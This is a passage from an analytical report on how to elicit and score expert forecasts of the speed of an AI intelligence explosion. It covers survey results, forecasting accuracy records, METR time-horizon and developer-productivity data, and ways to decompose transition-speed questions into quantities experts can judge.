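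The two groups also explained their differences by where they work. Company researchers said they had seen progress first-hand and had watched earlier objections prove wrong. They could discuss self-improving AI openly at work, and their leaders encouraged it. Academics described a culture where criticism is rewarded and people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that raising the subject of self-improving AI could make a researcher look like a crackpot. But people who already believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join these companies, and sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors.

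These explanations make it hard to know which group to trust. Company researchers may know more about what current systems can do, but they also have more at stake, and going with the majority would only reflect who was on the panel. In the AI Impacts survey, the share of people working in industry was only 61% as high among respondents as among non-respondents. If industry researchers expect faster transitions, as these interviews suggest, the survey may have underrepresented that view.

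LEAP found no such divide, and the differences between its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. That may be because LEAP's questions were mostly about benchmarks, adoption and investment, while the interviews were about AI that improves itself. People can disagree about self-improvement and still expect similar benchmark scores in 2030. But the divide in the interviews could also be due in large part to chance or the choice of participants, since it is based on seven current company researchers and nine academics.

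The interviews provide reasons rather than estimates of speed. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, each time faster and better, until the process no longer needs human intervention. This definition has no time limit, so two people could both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about whether it would take months or decades. The classification of views is also somewhat uncertain because one researcher developed the themes alone and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants into the categories shown in the charts.

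Many participants also expected companies to keep their most capable research systems to themselves. If so, outsiders might not know when AI research had become fully automated, so they couldn't measure how long the rest of the transition took. Asking about milestones that companies have to announce would avoid this problem, but the measured interval would depend partly on when companies chose to publish.

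### No weights from seed questions

None of these projects used seed questions to weight experts. AI Impacts averaged everyone's HLMI curves with equal weight and reported unweighted medians for the transition questions. Each respondent who estimated when AI would do specific tasks received only four, too few to score an individual reliably even where AI has since done the task. LEAP and the pilot reported medians or averages for each group of participants, and Field and colleagues didn't ask for numbers that anyone could score.

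The pilot came closest to using seeds. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with probabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute's full write-up compares the forecasts of participants who were more and less accurate on those questions. But the questions weren't about AI, and Colson and Cooke found that results on general knowledge don't predict how well experts judge uncertainty in their own fields.

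Including superforecasters is also a way of selecting by performance. Geopolitical tournaments test forecasting more directly than a general-knowledge test does, but the task is still very different from judging how fast AI could improve itself. LEAP and the pilot both report superforecasters' answers separately, so readers have to decide how much weight to give them.

LEAP could eventually go further, because the same people answer many questions that resolve within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions such as the coding test and see what they believe about other subjects. Murphy and colleagues have already similarly compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other, so giving the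 accurate forecasters extra weight would probably have barely changed the public's overall forecast.

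## How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

An analyst considering whether to weight experts by their records would want to know whether some people forecast AI progress reliably better than others, and whether the better forecasters share a view of the long run. The several sets of AI forecasts that have resolved show only small differences in skill between groups, and so far accuracy has not been associated with any particular view of the distant future.

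### Forecasts from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report on the results, covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

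Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to each actual result, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

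| Observed outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress, but the experts were less surprised by each of the four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four came from the same few years of rapid progress in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

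The experts had no such advantage in other fields. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. The experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant.

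Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that simple rules did well because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rules would miss a sudden acceleration in AI progress, so their success in this tournament is no reason to prefer them for forecasting transition speed.

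The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. This is discouraging for using short-run scores to settle long-run disputes, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because scores from 38 questions contain a lot of luck. If only a tenth of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people. The long-term estimates were also about risk rather than speed, and two people who expect the same takeoff can disagree about how dangerous it would be.

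Some of the tournament's other questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from 421 people. Most came through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. On each question, between 111 and 149 people also gave an optional range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

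| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
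| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should have. These forecasters judged their uncertainty about benchmarks far better than British experts judged theirs about COVID-19. The OSWorld figure may slightly overstate how well the forecasters did, because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis.

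The most accurate median forecast, 40% on FrontierMath, was partly luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The overall median was nearly perfect because it combined two groups who were wrong in opposite directions. The RE-Bench result came from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks untested models might have scored higher.

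The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. AI Digest had given participants an outdated figure for OpenAI, which explains part of the error. Epoch AI puts the true starting value at about $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

### Different timelines, similar scores

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The first group's average accuracy score was −0.014 and the second's was 0.059, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time.

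One reason for the tie is that bold forecasters gained on Cybench but lost on SWE-bench Verified. Another is that an expert can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect HLMI to take decades, if they think high scores are weak evidence of ability to do real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree more about what a benchmark score means than about what the next score will be.

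AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the benchmark forecasts were about right, but calls it naive to conclude from this that HLMI is on track for 2030, the participants' median date. The camp that expected HLMI later was just as accurate as the camp that expected it sooner, which undermines that inference. Three of the project's staff who shared their names did well: Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo and Larsen lost the most ground on RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than occurred. The staff members' good results only weakly support their camp's long-run views, because the camp as a whole did no better than the other.

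### LEAP's forecasts

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) have mostly underestimated progress on the technical questions with early results. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a quarter of the panel's superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

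A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The previous leaders had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about one time in six. The question resolves on the best score by any model, so with many models taking the test, luck is more likely to raise the result than lower it. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but two or three programming problems may account for a five-year error in the forecast.

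Their forecasts of METR's time horizon are better evidence. In the survey of April and May 2026, panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks earlier, the best horizon had been 1.5 hours.

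METR updated its measurements again in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon has grown at that rate since May, it passed the experts' year-end median within about two weeks and reached eight hours in early October. The median expert had given even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

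### The developer trial

Experts made the opposite error about AI's effect on people's work, overestimating how much it would help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI.

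Neither the developers nor the outside experts had expected this result. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also collected forecasts from 34 economists, who predicted a 39% reduction, and 54 machine learning experts, who predicted 38%. These experts had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn money for accuracy, but the penalty for a large error was mild. Under the usual $50 prize, someone who predicted a 39% reduction would still have received about $18. The experts gave only single numbers, so it is unknown whether a range from them would have included the true answer.

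The two professions made practically the same mistake, so the result doesn't favour either kind of expertise. It does show that good judgment can be narrow. The developers judged fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times both with and without AI, but they were wrong about whether AI would speed up or slow down their work.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% range from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new developers was 4% less, and its range also included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and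 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

The experts were clearly wrong about early 2025, but nobody can say how wrong their numbers would be for today's tools, because as AI became more useful, the people who gained most from it dropped out of the experiment. A panel that forecast AI's effect on researchers' speed could likewise have no reliable result to score its forecasts against when the effect becomes large.

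### Benchmarks and effects in the world

These results don't fit the common idea that forecasters underestimate technical progress and overestimate its effects. Experts overestimated how much AI would speed up programmers, but participants in the AI Digest survey underestimated how much customers would pay for it. OpenAI also raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, though the participants had given this only a 30% chance.

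An older set of forecasts had similarly mixed results. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of relevant publications, so a forecaster's record on benchmarks would have been a poor guide even to their bias on other indicators of AI progress. Prieto found that about 70% of the final forecasts did better than chance, but the average score was well below Metaculus's average for numerical questions.

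Part of the problem is that benchmarks and ordinary work reward different abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These skills may matter a great deal for research, but forecasters have had few measurements of them to extrapolate from.

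*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The two kinds of figure measure different things, since staff bring messy problems, whereas benchmark tasks have clear instructions and automatic checks. A forecaster who predicted the benchmark perfectly could still be wrong by a factor of 30 or more about the length of tasks AI can complete in a laboratory's own work.

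The speed of AI research is even harder to measure. METR's evaluators had unusual access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Their headline estimate is that the pace of progress has about doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Forecasters who had predicted 1.3 and 2.5 could therefore both claim to have been right.

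### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, but the forecasts can't be fully scored until the questions resolve at the end of December. Some already look too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

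By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. Faisal reports that in November, leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is near the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March figure, though METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. Cotra, one of the best forecasters of 2025, therefore had to revise a twelve-month forecast by a factor of four within two months, and may then have raised it too far.

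The measurements are also too imprecise to separate forecasters whose predictions are close together. The 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster could therefore predict the horizon well by extending a steady trend, yet misjudge how quickly the underlying ability was growing.

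In March 2026, traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* spread 70% of their probability almost evenly over four answers, from less than 3 months to 4.5 months. They gave 17% to the range containing 3.6 months, the doubling time reported in November. If that figure holds until the market resolves, it will reveal little about who understood AI progress best, because anyone who followed the recent trend would have been close.

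The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025 in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concludes that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures included. The largest error was about how much the public would worry about AI, and China had not consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario predicted it would. The forecasters chose the measures and graded themselves, but they published specific predictions that others can check. Events so far have been much closer to the scenario than most experts would have expected in 2022.

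All of these forecasts concern progress towards automated research, not the speed of the transition that follows. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) explains why success in forecasting the first is weaker evidence about the second. Davidson learned from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is better at research than expected and improving faster, and so now expects full automation much sooner. But whether progress then accelerates depends on how strong the feedback loop is when the supply of computing power is fixed. The observed doubling is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up. The shortage could still begin to matter a little later, which Davidson had always thought more plausible, so the result only moderately raised Davidson's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion.

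## Turning transition speed into quantities experts can judge

Earlier surveys and forecasts used different milestones, so an analyst who wants comparable answers from a panel has to specify where the interval starts, where it ends and what the experts should assume about the world in between. Splitting the interval into parts may also help, because many experts know something about how AI research is going now but nobody has observed a superintelligence.

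### Start and end points

Mowshowitz notes that a "time until" something in AI may mean the time until a system has certain capabilities, until humans can no longer change course, or until everyone is dead. "Powerful AI" is also too vague to score. Anthropic had predicted it by early 2027, and in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research had to write a more precise version of the prediction before giving it a probability of about 6%.

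The AI Futures Model has three milestones between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, and the project's latest forecasts include two of them. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can replace all of a company's human researchers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the top human experts in nearly every kind of mental work.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, used a different interval in an earlier model. It runs from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, and he measured it in effective compute, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Training GPT-4 took about 10²⁴ operations, and an older estimate for human-level AI was 10³⁵. The gap therefore had to be smaller than a factor of 100 billion, but that limit allows almost any transition speed.

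| | Start | End | What a judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, longer interval | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | How far AI is ahead of the best humans |
| AI Futures Model, shorter interval | SAR | TED-AI | Whether a company could do without human researchers |
| Davidson's earlier model | AI can do 20% of jobs | AI can do all jobs | Which jobs AI could do, even if nobody uses it for them |
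| AI Impacts survey | HLMI | AI vastly better than humans at all professions | What counts as "vastly" |

Davidson's interval mostly covers the approach to human-level AI, while the others mostly cover the period after it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland says the *AI 2027* scenario allows about a year from automated coding to superintelligence. Because the Automated Coder arrives before AI research is fully automated, anyone who accepts that figure should give a shorter time when the question starts at full automation.

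An outsider would struggle to recognise most of these milestones. For example, a company has a SAR when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. No company will face that choice, and only its own staff could guess what it would choose. An analyst could instead rely on independent evaluators inside the company, like those METR sent to Anthropic. The evaluators might declare AI research fully automated once AI systems have chosen, run and interpreted all the experiments for three months, and human researchers would have sped up the work by less than 5%.

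The end point is harder to test. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional. If the median professional scores 60 on a test and the best human scores 90, superintelligence would have to score 150, which is impossible if the maximum is 100. Evaluators would need measures without a ceiling, such as how fast AI solves research problems with checkable answers. They would also have to choose the fields and the required margin before the transition began.

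### Wording the question

A target question might then read:

> Suppose that evaluators confirm in 2028 that AI does all of one company's AI research. Assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development and that the company's computing power doubles every year. What is the probability that no AI system will pass the agreed test of superintelligence within 50 years? If one does pass, how many months after the confirmation will it pass? Give the numbers that you think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

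Measuring the transition from the milestone keeps the answer usable when timelines change. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026, so an analyst who had asked only for dates would have had to ask again.

The question about failure is needed because an expert can't express "never" as a number of months. Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that no system passes, and a median of 24 months if one does. The chance of a transition within 24 months is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the expert's overall median is longer than 24 months. An expert who gives a 60% chance of failure has no overall median within the 50 years.

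An expert's answer can depend on whether computing power is assumed to grow. In some of the AI Futures Model's simulations, AI gets from SAR to superintelligence in months. In others, the feedback loop fades, and reaching superintelligence requires more hardware. An expert who expects the loop to fade might answer "never" if computing power stays fixed and "eight years" if it doubles annually.

Estimates of transition speed also depend on policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because research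 continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. A four-month delay would matter little in a ten-year transition but a lot in a six-month one. Each expert could give one estimate assuming no slowdown and another assuming the policies they expect.

### Present speed-up and the pace of automation

NUREG-1150 broke accident questions into parts, and AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* does the same for takeoff. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long humans alone would need to cross it, and then how much AI would speed up the work. Suppose humans would need eight years, and AI makes research 5 times as fast during the first half of the work and 20 times as fast during the second. The gap then takes 4/5 + 4/20 = 1 year. The first half takes nearly ten months of that year, so the total depends more on the early speed-up than on the larger one later.

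AI's present speed-up is the part that experts can observe most directly, but "speed-up" can refer to overall progress or to each employee's productivity, so an analyst has to tell the experts which to estimate. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report on Anthropic that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and they stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If progress grew only with the square root of labour, for instance because computing power was scarce, employees would have to become about 2.9 times as productive to speed up progress that much.

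Evidence on the pace of automation is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected a SAR in late 2027. But Naam points out that between June and October, the length of the tasks AI could complete in OpenAI's work grew far more slowly than such forecasts implied. An analyst could ask experts when the automated share will reach 50%, 90% and 99%. A long gap between an expert's dates for 90% and 99% would show that the expert expects a few hard-to-automate tasks to delay the transition.

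### Returns to research effort

Once AI does all the research, much depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation, which says, leaving out constants:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves.

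Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called *r*.

If research labour parallelises perfectly, then λ = 1 and β = 1/r, and each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. At r = 1.9 this factor is 0.72, so if the first doubling takes 3 months, the next three take about 2.2, 1.6 and 1.1 months. The table shows when progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start.

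| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | Never | – |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 15 months | 3,200-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 10 months | 130-fold |

At *r* = 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast only if software can become a million times more efficient on the same hardware. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. A low *r* therefore delays a tenfold pace and makes it less likely to happen at all.

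Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They use the averages for the three subfields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long training efficiency now takes to double.

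A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the frictions. With *r* unchanged, lowering λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to 23, and lowering it to 0.5 lengthens them to 44. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but an analyst also needs λ to work out how quickly.

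The estimates of *r* are very uncertain too. Their 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so some gains credited to research may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make those estimates too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, and this could bias *r* in either direction.

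Both calculations assume that AI already does all the research, that *r* stays constant, and that data and computing power never limit progress. They also leave out the jump in labour when research becomes fully automated. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run AIs equivalent to 2 million to 200 million researchers. With λ = 1, going from 2,000 human researchers to 2 million would immediately make progress a thousand times as fast, even before any feedback, which is hard to believe. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few percent a year, and that the equations may fail for extremely large amounts of labour. The size of the initial jump therefore needs its own question.

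Even the symbol *r* can cause confusion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the growth equation as dA/dt = kA^r, where *r* equals 1 + λ − β. His *r* and the one used by Chan and colleagues both have a threshold at 1, but if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Ord's *r* is 1.5 and theirs is 2. An analyst could avoid the symbol by asking, "If AI software becomes twice as efficient with no new hardware, how long will the next doubling take compared with the last?" An expert can answer that without using either equation, just as the experts in the joint US-European reactor study could estimate a gas concentration without knowing the computer program.

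### Experiments and training time

AI researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which use computing power. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone can't drive an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this limit by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can sometimes predict from small experiments what will work at a large scale, and they may get better at it.

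Experts could estimate how many times more computing power a useful experiment will need if the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger. An expert who answers 100 thinks this need would prevent a software-driven explosion, while one who answers 2 thinks it would hardly limit one.

Ord highlights the generation time, the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. In mathematical models, explosive growth often heads towards infinity at a finite date, but Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. A long training run would prevent that. In the worked example, once progress is ten times as fast, software efficiency doubles about every ten days, yet training a leading model can take three months. To sustain that pace, companies would have to keep improving existing models instead of training new ones, or learn to train much faster. Ord expects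 a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when nobody can shorten the loop any further, so it would be useful to ask experts for the shortest generation time they consider possible.

### The distance to superintelligence

The panel also has to judge how far AI must improve after it has automated AI research. Lifland and colleagues all think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Their latest forecasts, from November 2026, give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Suppose one forecaster gives a SAR a 70% chance of arriving by then and TED-AI a 50% chance. If a SAR arrives before 2028, the chance that TED-AI does too is 0.5/0.7, or 71%. The forecasters therefore seem to think that the step from a SAR to TED-AI could easily take only months.

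They also consulted a simple model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in around a year if software alone can drive an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz is slightly more cautious and puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little below 50%.

The December 2025 forecasts covered the longer interval from Automated Coder to superintelligence. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that this interval would last less than a year and a 43% chance that it would last less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

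In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long gap between SAR and TED-AI usually argue that this step depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. METR's report gives them no reason to revise that argument. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it closely.

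The objection identifies a weakness in the AI Futures Model, whose makers call its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". Chan and colleagues also say that AI may have to rely on slower and costlier feedback from the real world in fields such as biology. A panel could therefore estimate separately how long AI would take to become superhuman in, for example, mathematics, biology and management. Superintelligence requires superhuman ability in nearly all fields, so the slowest field would largely determine how long the transition takes.

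### What decomposition can hide

Splitting the question into parts shows where experts disagree. Suppose one expert expects a transition of one year and another expects twenty. If both estimate r = 1.4 and disagree only about how much computing power experiments will need, the panel knows what evidence to look for. An analyst can also replace one input and recalculate. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's earlier model predicts artificial general intelligence in 2040 with its original settings, but in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms.

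The parts may depend on one another, though, like the seismologists' values for a and b. Suppose an expert thinks that humans alone would need either 5 or 20 years to get from automated research to superintelligence, and that AI will make the work either 5 or 20 times as fast, with even odds in each case. If the two are independent, the most likely answer is one year, with a 25% chance each of three months and four years. But if the AI that passes the starting test is weaker than expected, humans alone would need longer and the speed-up would be smaller. If the two always go together like this, the answer is either three months or four years, with even odds.

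In 17% of the AI Futures Model's December 2025 simulations, improvements in research taste alone would have made each doubling of AI's research speed-up take less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The share was 35% among simulations in which AI reached superhuman coding in 2027, partly because the forecasters had linked the parameters for coding and research taste.

A shared model can also be wrong in a way that varying the inputs doesn't reveal. Less than three months before their November update, the project's forecasters each entered their own estimates into the same model. Even the most aggressive resulting forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. METR's estimate could be too high, but if it is right, all of those forecasts were too narrow or too slow. An analyst could guard against this by asking experts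 to estimate the whole duration before showing them any model. Anyone whose direct answer was far from the calculated one could then say which they trusted and why.

### If institutions set the pace

Some experts would object that these parts are nearly all about research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that changes in people and organisations, more than capabilities, will determine how fast it has effects. A hospital, for instance, can't rely on a better diagnostic system until it has tested the system, trained its staff and settled who is liable for mistakes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance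 on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to the related view that AI is a normal technology. The forecasters call their biggest disagreement with that view "paradigmatic". They expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that their opponents' assumptions about its limits no longer matter.

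The institutional argument is stronger for AI's effects on society than for research inside a company. A company can use a better system for its own research almost immediately, without waiting for hospitals or courts. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is a more direct reason to doubt a fast transition, because choosing what to research is an open-ended task.

A panel can accommodate both views by estimating two intervals from the same starting point, one ending at superintelligence and the other at a visible social effect, such as the first year in which world economic output grows by 15%. An expert could then answer 18 months for superintelligence and 25 years for the economy without contradiction. Governments would need both figures because they could write many rules for workplaces and hospitals as those institutions adopted AI, but people could misuse it for cyberattacks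 without waiting for others to adopt it.

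## Which seed questions could calibrate AI experts

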